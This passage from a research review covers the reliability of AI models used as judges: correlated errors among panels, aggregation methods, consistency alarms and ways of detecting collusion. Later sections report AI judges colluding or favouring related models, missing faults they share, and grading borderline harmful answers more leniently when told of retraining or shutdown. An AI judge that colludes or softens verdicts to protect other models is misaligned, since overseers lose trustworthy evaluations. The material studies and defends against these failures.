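With the audit's average figures, this is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or .88, above the audit's threshold of .80. If the variance among the essays had been a quarter as large, the same judges would have scored .65 and failed. The estimates of severity in points don't have this weakness, because they compare the judges with human scores.

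In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use a related model to predict which of a panel's decisions are wrong. When the panel compared chatbot answers, its majority was wrong in 34% of all comparisons and in 20% of the half that the model rated least likely to be wrong. The model uses no trusted grades, so like any consensus check it can miss mistakes that all the judges share.

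### From essays to AI outputs

Students wrote the audit's essays, and judges may behave differently on work by AI models. Zhang and Yang found that a judge's behavior can change greatly with the kind of work. The Mistral model that gave nearly all proposals the same score could still tell good from bad in code review.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used many-facet Rasch measurement on 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people and 17 small open models had rated each summary on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source. The quality estimates from people and AI judges had a correlation of .37, which rose to .69 when the analysis included only expert raters and the larger models.

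Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each summary strayed from the statistical model's predictions, which account for the summary's quality and the raters' severity. The deviations in people's ratings barely correlated with those in AI judges' ratings (.09). AI judges were especially erratic on consistency, which requires checking the summary against its source, while people were more erratic on coherence.

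On these summaries, items that were easy for people were mostly not unusually easy for AI judges, which matters for choosing anchors. AI judges were more erratic than usual on 47% of the ratings where people were steadier than usual, compared with 50% of all ratings.

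## Nine AI judges worth about two independent votes

A developer who doesn't trust a single AI judge can ask several and take the majority answer. This works well in theory. If nine judges each answer 68% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, the majority is right 87% of the time, and adding more such judges moves that figure closer to 100%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

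Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far it holds for AI judges. The panel had nine models from seven families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two of the tests, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. Each of these three tests had 1,000 items. Every item had been labelled by 100 people, so Kohli used their most common answer as the trusted one. A fourth test, from the benchmark RewardBench, asked which of two AI answers was better.

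| | Sentences (MNLI) | Sentences (SNLI) | Hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | Preferences (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Nine independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tests and nearly matched it on the fourth. But a developer needs trusted answers to identify that judge, and the panel was supposed to make those answers unnecessary.

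### Deriving the effective number

Kohli measured how often each pair of judges was wrong on the same items. If the two judges' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the correlation between their errors is

*φ* = (share of items both get wrong − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. Two judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were unrelated. On the first set of sentences, the average correlation was 0.391, which would raise the 9% to 17%.

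Suppose that each judge's error has variance *σ*². The average of *n* independent judges has variance *σ*²/*n*. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the covariances between them add to the total, and the variance of their average is

(*σ*²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6, and five judges are already worth almost 2.

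Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

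People did better on the same items. Kohli drew ten of each item's 100 human labels at random, and these carried 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which would be 3.9 to 5.5 for nine labels. However, the labels did not come from the same ten people on every item. The comparison also favours people, because the trusted answer is whatever most of them chose. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as correct, and an AI judge that avoids it counts as wrong.

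### Whether difficult items explain the correlation

Judges could make the same mistakes simply because some items are hard. Kohli tested this explanation in three ways, counting an item as hard if people disagreed about it.

The first was the simulation in the table. Kohli divided the items into three levels of difficulty and recorded how often each judge gave each answer at each level. The simulation drew every judge's vote independently from these frequencies and predicted 94% accuracy on the first set of sentences, 22 points more than the panel achieved. Allowing for difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three.

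The second was a permutation test, which shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This keeps each judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation after shuffling was 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near 0.391.

Finally, Kohli found 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, where independent errors would produce fewer than one. Some of these may not be real mistakes. On 22 of them, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the "correct" answer, and on average 35% had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the effective number of independent votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

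These tests don't rule out that some items are easy for people but hard for AI models in general. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 72 language models. Once its statistical model included difficulty, the remaining correlations shrank sharply, and some that had been strongly positive became slightly negative. Distinguishing a shared habit from a question that is hard for every model doesn't help a developer who relies on a majority vote, because the majority is wrong in both cases. It does matter for detecting collusion, because two judges failing the same questions isn't suspicious if nearly all models fail them.

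### Correlated errors in other studies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel more accurate but less diverse.

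*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models would be worth 1.2 votes. Some correlation is unavoidable, though, because nobody can foresee the outcome. Two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens.

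*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to panels. It used seven models, with three prompts each, to check whether 12,726 product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The 21 judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the panel did better than any single judge and agreed with the final labels 95% of the time.

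The 95% is partly circular, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original computer-generated label whenever the panel agreed with it. An expert decided only the 1,416 disputed cases and sided with the panel in 786, or 56%. But the expert audited 400 undisputed cases and overturned 12, none among the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. In Kohli's first test, by contrast, 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. The effective number of votes measures a panel's redundancy, and a redundant panel can still be accurate if the task suits its judges.

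It doesn't show how often a whole panel will fail at once, either. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three judges are fully independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of items. With the same error rates and pairwise correlations, they are all wrong on 25% of items if the number of wrong judges is always odd, and on none if it is always even.

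*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. Because there are only 17 of them, the exact size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

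Choosing judges from different families also does less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the share of false claims that two judges both accept into two parts:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are now the judges' error rates on false claims. If both are 20% and the correlation is 0.36, the judges share errors on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% brings it down to 6.8%. In tests of 15 open models, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing different families did lower the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts they didn't fall at all.

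### Dawid–Skene estimation

Majority voting counts every judge equally. Dawid–Skene estimation, published in 1979, tries to infer which judges deserve more weight, using only how much they agree with one another. It has four steps.

1. Treat the majority answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. Count how often each judge gives each answer when the provisional answer is "pass", and again when it is "fail".
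3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item deserves a pass. A judge that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

This is the same expectation-maximisation procedure that Piech and colleagues tried on student grades, applied to categories instead of points. Because it estimates a separate error rate for each kind of answer, it can give less weight to a judge's passes than to its fails.

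Step 3 multiplies the judges' odds together, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the true answer. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and all say "pass", the method multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the three are copies of one another, it should multiply the odds by only 4.

The error can also reverse the ranking of judges, much as three colluding students could take over Hamer's weighting. Suppose three identical judges answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two independent judges each answer 90% correctly. The three identical judges decide every majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. It estimates the accuracy of the two better judges at only 66%, the share of questions on which each agrees with the three (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates.

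In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene estimation did best on the hypotheses, where it raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. On the first set of sentences, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on trusted answers closed less than 1% of the gap there. A third method, which used trusted answers to discount judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on the hypotheses.

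Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges, not the method of combining them. But two of the three methods tested assume that the judges are independent, and the third was unstable, so the tests don't rule out a better method.

### Aggregation that models shared causes

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that describes how strongly they tend to vote together. If two judges usually agree whatever the truth is, their agreement counts for less. With six judges, this method was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time on three tasks, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. It learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items without trusted answers.

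How closely judges agree can be evidence of whether an answer is sound. Suppose each judge passes half of all sound answers and half of all faulty ones, so a single vote is useless, but the judges split on sound answers and nearly all vote the same way on faulty ones. A method that assumes the judges are independent can't tell sound answers from faulty ones, however large the panel is. With enough judges, a method that measures their agreement can identify almost every faulty answer.

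*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models shared causes instead of links between particular pairs of judges. It assumes that a few hidden factors influence all the scores. One is quality, and the others might be the answer's length or style. It estimates these factors from how the judges' scores vary together, then combines the scores according to how closely each judge follows the quality factor.

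*CARE* had the smallest error on all six sets of numerical scores. Its largest improvement was over majority voting, with 26.8% lower error, and on the same data its error was 9% lower than a plain average's. On six sets of classifications and preferences, one of its two versions was the most accurate in five, but choosing the wrong version could give worse results than a simple majority. Dawid–Skene estimation was unpredictable with AI judges in the same comparison. It beat the majority by more than 10 points on summaries but fell 15 points behind it on two sets of preferences.

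*CARE* still has to identify which factor represents quality, and by default it selects the one that most strongly influences the judges as a group. If that factor were length, the method would reward long answers, the same kind of shortcut that can defeat peer prediction. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated anchors to identify the right factor. Gorbett and colleagues prove a related limit for pairs of contradictory claims. If two judges both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are indistinguishable from those of two correct judges, so no statistic based on the verdicts alone can detect the mistake without further assumptions.

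### An honest panel that looks like a ring

A check designed to find colluding students might flag any pair of graders that agree much more than independent graders would. It would flag every pair in Kohli's panel, even though the judges were labelling pairs of sentences, a task that didn't reward agreement. After shuffling, the average correlation was 0.060, and chance would typically move a single pair's correlation by about 0.03 over 1,000 items. The least similar pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.161, about three standard errors above the shuffled average. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603. Based on their error rates, both were wrong on about 234 of the 1,000 items, compared with 103 if their errors had been independent.

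If a judge that always gave the trusted answer joined this panel, a developer who removed the judge that disagreed most with the others would remove that one. The vote splits imply that an average member agreed with the majority of the other eight on about 77% of the first set of sentences. The perfect judge would have agreed with the panel on only 72%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often a correct minority can be outvoted. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. On about 14% of the questions, the models that were right were outliers. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made the mistake look like a consensus.

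Sometimes neither side of a disagreement is wrong. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the rules left examiners to judge the quality of the reasoning, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Both readings were coherent, but none of the AI judges reproduced the minority one. A consensus check would flag this examiner as a rogue. A developer who chose the AI judge that agreed best with the three examiners would unintentionally favour the majority reading.

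*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) recommends checking whether judges agree with one another much more than they agree with the truth. If they do, their consensus deserves little confidence. Both this check and an effective number of votes calculated from errors require trusted answers. In Kohli's data, the estimate of that number stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so a developer could measure a panel's redundancy with a few hundred anchors.

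### Telling likeness from collusion

AI judges normally agree more than independent judges would, so a search for collusion needs a separate baseline for each pair. Kim and colleagues' analysis is a starting point. They used each model's accuracy, and whether the two models came from the same company, to predict how often the pair would choose the same wrong answer. On the larger of their two leaderboards, they also used the models' size and architecture. These factors explained 61% of the variation between pairs on one leaderboard and 34% on the other.

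The unexplained part can be large without any collusion. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of 14,042 questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four. A common origin would be one explanation, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Collusion is implausible, because neither model could gain from giving the other's wrong answers on a multiple-choice test.

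It is safer to measure a pair's normal similarity directly, on neutral work of the kind the judges will grade. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges from three companies scored the work of 32 models. Claude's and GPT's scores correlated at about 0.77, Gemini's and GPT's at 0.71, and Claude's and Gemini's at 0.69. This order was consistent across the models they graded. But Claude and Gemini, the least similar pair here, were the most similar in Kohli's test. This study measured the correlation of scores and Kohli's measured the correlation of errors, so a baseline from one task may be wrong for another.

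Collusion should show up as a departure from this baseline only when a particular model's work is being judged. Suppose judge A misses 20% of the faults in other models' answers but 35% of the faults in model B's. With 100 faulty answers of each kind, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. The difference would be easy to miss in a panel's overall agreement, which also depends on the quality of the work. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, the judges' scores correlated at up to 0.88 on work by the weakest models but only about 0.55 to 0.65 on work by two of the strongest. A developer should therefore compare B's answers with other models' answers of the same quality.

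Even then, A may miss B's faults because it has the same blind spots. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given.

A developer could separate the two explanations by showing A the same faulty answers in different wording and under another model's name. If A still misses 35% of the faults, the cause is probably a blind spot. If the miss rate falls to 20%, A was reacting to the author or the style. That reaction could be a harmless preference for familiar writing, so evidence of collusion would also have to show that A's leniency depends on how the grade will affect B.

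Another useful control is a condition in which the models can't coordinate. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion among AI agents, includes a condition with no secret channel between the agents. Three people rated 36 transcripts from its conditions for signs of collusion. They agreed fairly well when using a simple rubric (0.76, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately when using the most complex one (0.51), so even people who can read what the agents wrote may disagree about what counts as collusion. Removing the channel may not be enough for judges that share a base model, since copies could behave alike without exchanging messages.

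All these comparisons need some work on which the judges have no reason to cheat. If the judges favoured AI-written answers everywhere, for example, the baseline would already include that bias, and their agreement would never rise above it. Trusted grades would reveal that the judges were too lenient towards such answers, but not whether they shared an aim or a mistake.

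## Alarms that need no trusted grades

Every consensus check described so far relies on an assumption about the raters, usually that most are honest or that their errors are independent. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel's "no-knowledge alarm" is a check that needs neither assumption and uses only counts of the judges' verdicts. If every item has a correct answer, the alarm going off proves that at least one judge has fallen short of a required accuracy, but little else.

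### Thirty disagreements

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases its alarms on the fact that two judges who disagree can't both be perfect. Suppose judges A and B each pass or fail the same 100 answers and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong about each disputed answer, so together they made at least 30 errors. At least one judge therefore made 15 or more errors and is no more than 85% accurate. If the developer requires both to be more than 85% accurate, at least one must have failed.

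More judges and more labels can make the conclusion stronger. Suppose three judges compare 100 pairs of answers, and each can choose the first, the second or a tie. They give three different verdicts on 30 pairs and agree on the rest. At least two judges must be wrong about each disputed pair, so the three make at least 60 errors in total. At least one judge therefore made 20 or more errors and is at most 80% accurate. Comparing only two of the judges would again give an upper limit of 85%.

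### The linear program

When the patterns of disagreement are messier, a computer has to do the counting. It can do this by solving a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are how many answers with each pattern of verdicts deserve each label. For example, one unknown is how many of the answers that A passed and B failed deserve a pass. The unknowns must meet three conditions.

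1. None of them is negative.
2. For each pattern of verdicts, they add up to the number of times that pattern occurred.
3. For each judge and each label, the number of correct verdicts is at least *t* times the number of answers that deserve the label, where *t* is the required accuracy.

The alarm sounds if no set of numbers meets all three conditions, because then no possible answer key would let every judge meet the requirement. NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, part of the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's software, gives an example in which two judges label ten items *a*, *b* or *c*. One uses the labels 5, 3 and 2 times, and the other 2, 3 and 5 times. Only three of the 66 possible combinations of label counts in the answer key would let both judges be more than 50% accurate on every label, but the alarm stays silent because one would be enough.

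Listing every possibility would be impractical, because three judges, three labels and 20 items give about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ of them for just one combination of label counts, according to NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets*. A linear program takes less than a second, though the software is only for research and education, according to NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*.

The alarms that Corrada-Emmanuel has tested are simpler. They use only how often each judge gives each label, not which items the judges disagree on. With two labels, this leads to a short rule. Suppose a judge fails *R* of *Q* answers, and *W* answers really deserve to fail. To be more than *t* accurate on both labels, the judge must fail more than *tW* of the bad answers and fewer than (1 − *t*)(*Q* − *W*) of the good ones. This means that

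*tW* < *R* < *tW* + (1 − *t*)*Q*.

*W* is unknown but the same for both judges, so if both meet the requirement, their values of *R* lie in the same range, which is (1 − *t*)*Q* wide. If their numbers of fails differ by that much or more, at least one judge has missed the requirement.

This version can miss a lot of disagreement. If A and B each passed 15 of their 30 disputed answers, their pass totals would be equal, and the simple alarm would not go off whatever the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges this weakness and shows that counting the pairs of verdicts on each item would fix it.

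### The arithmetic test

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) tested the alarm on three AI judges. The judges marked 281 answers to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. Google's PaLM 2 model wrote all the answers, which came from a collection of reasoning mistakes, so most of them (237) were wrong. The alarm didn't use the correct grades, but they show how accurate the judges were.

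| Judge | Answers it failed | Wrong answers it caught | Correct answers it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 89% | 48% |

Each judge had to be more than 50% accurate on wrong answers and also on correct ones. By the rule above, the alarm sounds if two judges' fail counts differ by about 140 or more. Mistral's and GPT-4's differed by 207, so the alarm sounded, and both judges had missed the requirement. It would have sounded for this pair at any requirement above about 26%.

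The alarm did not go off for Claude and Mistral, which differed by 119, even though Mistral had missed 89% of the wrong answers. A developer with only those two judges would have had no warning.

The separate requirement for each label matters here because a judge that gave every answer a failing grade would have been right on 84% of them, while GPT-4 was right on 83%.

### The MT-Bench test

The second test used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two AI answers or declare a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the combined vote of the people who built the benchmark. Corrada-Emmanuel first reported that the alarm sounded at a requirement of 50% on each label. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) then reported that it would sound at any requirement above 46%.

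The published counts don't support either figure. The table shows them, with an answer key that both graders could have matched quite well.

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's builders | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

With this key, the builders could have been right on 5 of the 6 comparisons where the first answer was better, 10 of the 15 where the second was better, and all 4 ties. GPT-4 could have been right on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4 in the same groups. Both graders would then be right at least two-thirds of the time on every label, so the alarm should not go off at 50%.

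No key allows much more than this. A grader can't use a label correctly more times than it uses the label, so the lower of the two counts for each label sets a limit. These limits add up to 4 + 10 + 3 = 17, which is 68% of 25, and because the counts must be whole numbers, the overall limit drops to two-thirds. The alarm should therefore sound only when the requirement is above 67%.

Corrada-Emmanuel could measure the graders' accuracy because other human experts had also voted on these comparisons. GPT-4 recognised 14% of the ties, and the builders were right on 25% of the comparisons in which the experts preferred the first answer. Both fell short of a 50% accuracy requirement, but this can't be proved from the graders' own counts.

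Human experts who graded MT-Bench agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If two experts disagree on 20% of items, they can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build an answer key from experts' votes should report limits like this along with the rate of agreement. The limit assumes that every item has one correct answer, so the alarm counts an error even when two experts give different but equally defensible grades.

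### What the alarm can't detect

The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault. In the first example, the counts would be the same whether A made all 30 errors, B made them all, or each made 15.

The alarm also can't detect errors that the judges share. Two judges that are each 80% accurate and err independently will disagree on about 32 of 100 answers, which is enough to prove that at least one of them is no more than 84% accurate. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, and the alarm doesn't go off even when the required accuracy is 100%. Correlated errors, which are common among AI judges, therefore make the alarm less sensitive. Collusion does too, because judges that arrange to pass each other's faulty work disagree less often than honest judges would.

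NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes another run of the arithmetic test in which this happened, with Gemini Pro replacing Claude. Gemini and Mistral each marked 27 answers as incorrect, so the simple alarm couldn't sound for that pair, whatever accuracy was required. They disagreed on 50 answers, which proves only that at least one of them was no more than 91% accurate. In fact, Gemini graded 21% of the answers correctly and Mistral 25%.

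GPT-4 was by far the most accurate of the three overall, but the other two could outvote it. The majority verdict was right on only 30% of the answers. A consensus check would have flagged GPT-4 as the rogue, and consensus weighting would have reduced its influence. GPT-4's disagreement was enough to set off the alarm, which does not depend on which side is right.

A developer who assumes that the judges' errors are independent can learn much more from the same counts. With three independent judges and two labels, the counts determine every judge's accuracy, except that a second solution, with right and wrong swapped, fits them equally well. In the Gemini run, this method estimated that 78% of the answers were wrong, close to the true 84%, while majority voting gave 16%. But it also estimated Mistral's accuracy on correct answers at 103.6%. That is impossible, so the errors can't have been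 fully independent, even though the measured correlations were tiny.

*BayesJudge* (2026) assumes instead that each rater's pattern of errors stays the same throughout the evaluation. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that without independence, a panel's verdicts give only a range of possible accuracies, and that narrowing that range requires outside evidence such as trusted grades.

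### Adding ten anchors

A few trusted grades can show which judge is probably at fault. For example, if experts grade a random ten of the 30 disputed answers and side with A on eight and B on two, B is probably at fault.

This is not yet proof. B has certainly made eight errors, but could still be 92% accurate if A is wrong about all 20 of the other disputed answers. Experts would have to side with A on 15 disputed answers to prove that B is no more than 85% accurate.

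It is strong evidence, though. If B were more than 85% accurate, it would be wrong on at most 14 of the 30 disputed answers. A random sample of ten of those answers would then include eight or more of B's errors at most 1.3% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the experts' verdicts.

| Experts side with A on | Estimated errors on all 30 disputed answers (A, B) | Chance of a result this bad for B if B is more than 85% accurate |
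|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 15, 15 | at most 55% |
| 6 of 10 | 12, 18 | at most 26% |
| 7 of 10 | 9, 21 | at most 8% |
| 8 of 10 | 6, 24 | at most 1.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 3, 27 | at most 0.1% |

If A is right on eight of the ten disputed answers that experts grade, the best estimate is that A is right on 24 of the 30 disputed answers and B on six, which would make A 18 percentage points more accurate overall. The other 70 answers don't affect this difference, because the judges gave the same verdicts on them. Experts therefore only need to grade disputed answers to find out which judge is better. Ten anchors drawn from all 100 answers would include only about three disputed ones.

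Measuring how accurate either judge is also requires anchors among the answers on which they agree.

| Agreed answers on which the judges are right | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 76% |
| 90% | 87% | 69% |
| 50% | 59% | 41% |

Shared errors are harder to rule out than B's errors were to find. If experts grade ten of the 70 agreed answers and find the judges right on all of them, there could still be as many as 16 shared errors among the 70, at 95% confidence. With 30 such anchors and the same result, the limit would fall to five.

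### How often agreement is wrong

Two studies from 2026 had people check both disputed and agreed verdicts. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* used two AI judges to decide whether AI tutors were sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with a student. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. In ten of the 100, both judges had passed a reply that the researchers considered sycophantic, which an alarm based on disagreement could not have caught.

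*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) found far fewer shared errors when it audited the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Language models classified each task in two rounds, and experts settled the 107 cases where the rounds disagreed. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 agreed cases, a sample weighted toward the types most likely to be problematic, and changed two labels. After adjusting for that weighting, the study estimated that about 12 of the 1,400 labels (0.85%) were wrong.

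A developer can't know in advance which of these situations applies, and they require very different numbers of anchors. If 10% of agreed verdicts are wrong, 29 random anchors have a 95% chance of including at least one shared error. If 12 of 1,400 verdicts are wrong, the same chance requires about 300 anchors.

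## AI judges with a stake in the result

In most of the tests described so far, the AI judges had no information about what would happen to the models they judged. In real use, a judge's instructions or files may mention that a low score leads to retraining or shutdown. Three experiments in 2026 gave language models this kind of information.

Such experiments can reveal leniency, favouritism and coordination. A judge is lenient if it softens its verdicts on all the work it judges. It shows favouritism if it softens them for some models but not for others whose work is equally good. Judges coordinate if each one's scores depend on what the others do or have agreed to do.

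### A note about retraining or shutdown

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges 1,520 fixed answers and asked whether each was safe or unsafe. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and from MT-Bench, which tests general quality. Some answers were safe and helpful, some were refusals, and some were overtly harmful. The rest were borderline, such as an answer about household chemicals that presented dangerous mixtures as general knowledge and left out the safety advice.

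Each judge assessed every answer four times, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. The first time, its standing instructions only called it a helpful assistant. The other three times, they also included a short note about consequences. One note said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

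A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the largest shift on the two safety benchmarks. It labeled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe without a note and 23.3% with the note about millions of users. The table shows the average change in unsafe verdicts across the three judges and three notes, calculated from the detailed results.

| Type of answer | HarmBench (points) | WildGuard (points) |
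|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Borderline | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Overtly harmful | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The notes had little effect on clear cases, and most of the leniency was on HarmBench. Gupta and colleagues report that in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, note, benchmark and type of answer, the judge was no stricter with the note than without it. Their detailed results show 56 such combinations, with the judge more lenient in 46 and unchanged in 10. On HarmBench, the judge was more lenient in 30 combinations and stricter in 3, while on WildGuard it was more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13.

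On MT-Bench, the notes made all three judges stricter about refusals, which are poor answers to harmless questions, so they were not simply approving more of everything.

On the borderline HarmBench answers, the threat of permanent shutdown had the weakest effect, an average of 4.3 points, compared with 6.4 for retraining and 7.0 for deployment. If the judges were protecting the models they judged, it should have had the strongest. The experiment also did not test an equally official-sounding note that mentioned no consequences, so the judges may have been reacting to the tone or the extra text.

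Gupta and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one judge, DeepSeek-R1. They searched its reasoning for all 4,560 verdicts that came with a note, using a list of words related to the consequences, and found none. DeepSeek-R1 could have mentioned the consequences in words that weren't on the list, so this doesn't prove that they were absent from its reasoning. The list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by accident in some of 4,560 passages, many of them about harmful content. A count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked properly.

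All three judges are open models from 2024 or early 2025, so current judges may react more or less strongly.

### Anchors that carry the same context

A developer could easily miss this kind of leniency. If the anchors are refusals and overtly harmful answers, which experts can grade with confidence, the judge would grade them about equally well with and without a note. If the anchors are borderline but come without the note, the developer would expect the judge to flag 331 of 1,000 such answers, but in live work it would flag only 233.

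The anchors therefore have to include borderline cases and carry the same context as live work. It also helps to show the judge each anchor twice, once with the note and once without. Because the answer is the same both times, the developer can see whether the verdicts differ without trusted grades, which are needed only to tell whether the change is harmful. On safe HarmBench answers, for example, the notes cut the false alarm rate of the judge Qwen2.5-72B from 10.0% to 7.3%.

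How many anchors this takes depends on the design. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the judge sees one set of answers with the note and a different set without it, each set needs

7.85 × (0.331 × 0.669 + 0.233 × 0.767) / 0.098² ≈ 330 answers.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. If the judge sees the same answers both times, the number is about

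7.85 × *d* / 0.098²,

where *d* is the share of verdicts that change in either direction. If all the changes are from unsafe to safe, *d* is 0.098 and 80 answers are enough. If 20% of verdicts change, some in each direction, the developer needs about 160.

Some verdicts would change between runs even without a note. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of a judge's results on individual prompts changed when the researchers repeated the same test. That judge was comparing pairs of answers, so the rate for safe-or-unsafe verdicts may differ. A developer should run the version without a note twice to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. Gupta and colleagues ran it once, with a setting that added randomness to DeepSeek-R1's answers. Some of that model's 9.8-point shift is probably chance, especially since it was the largest of many shifts.

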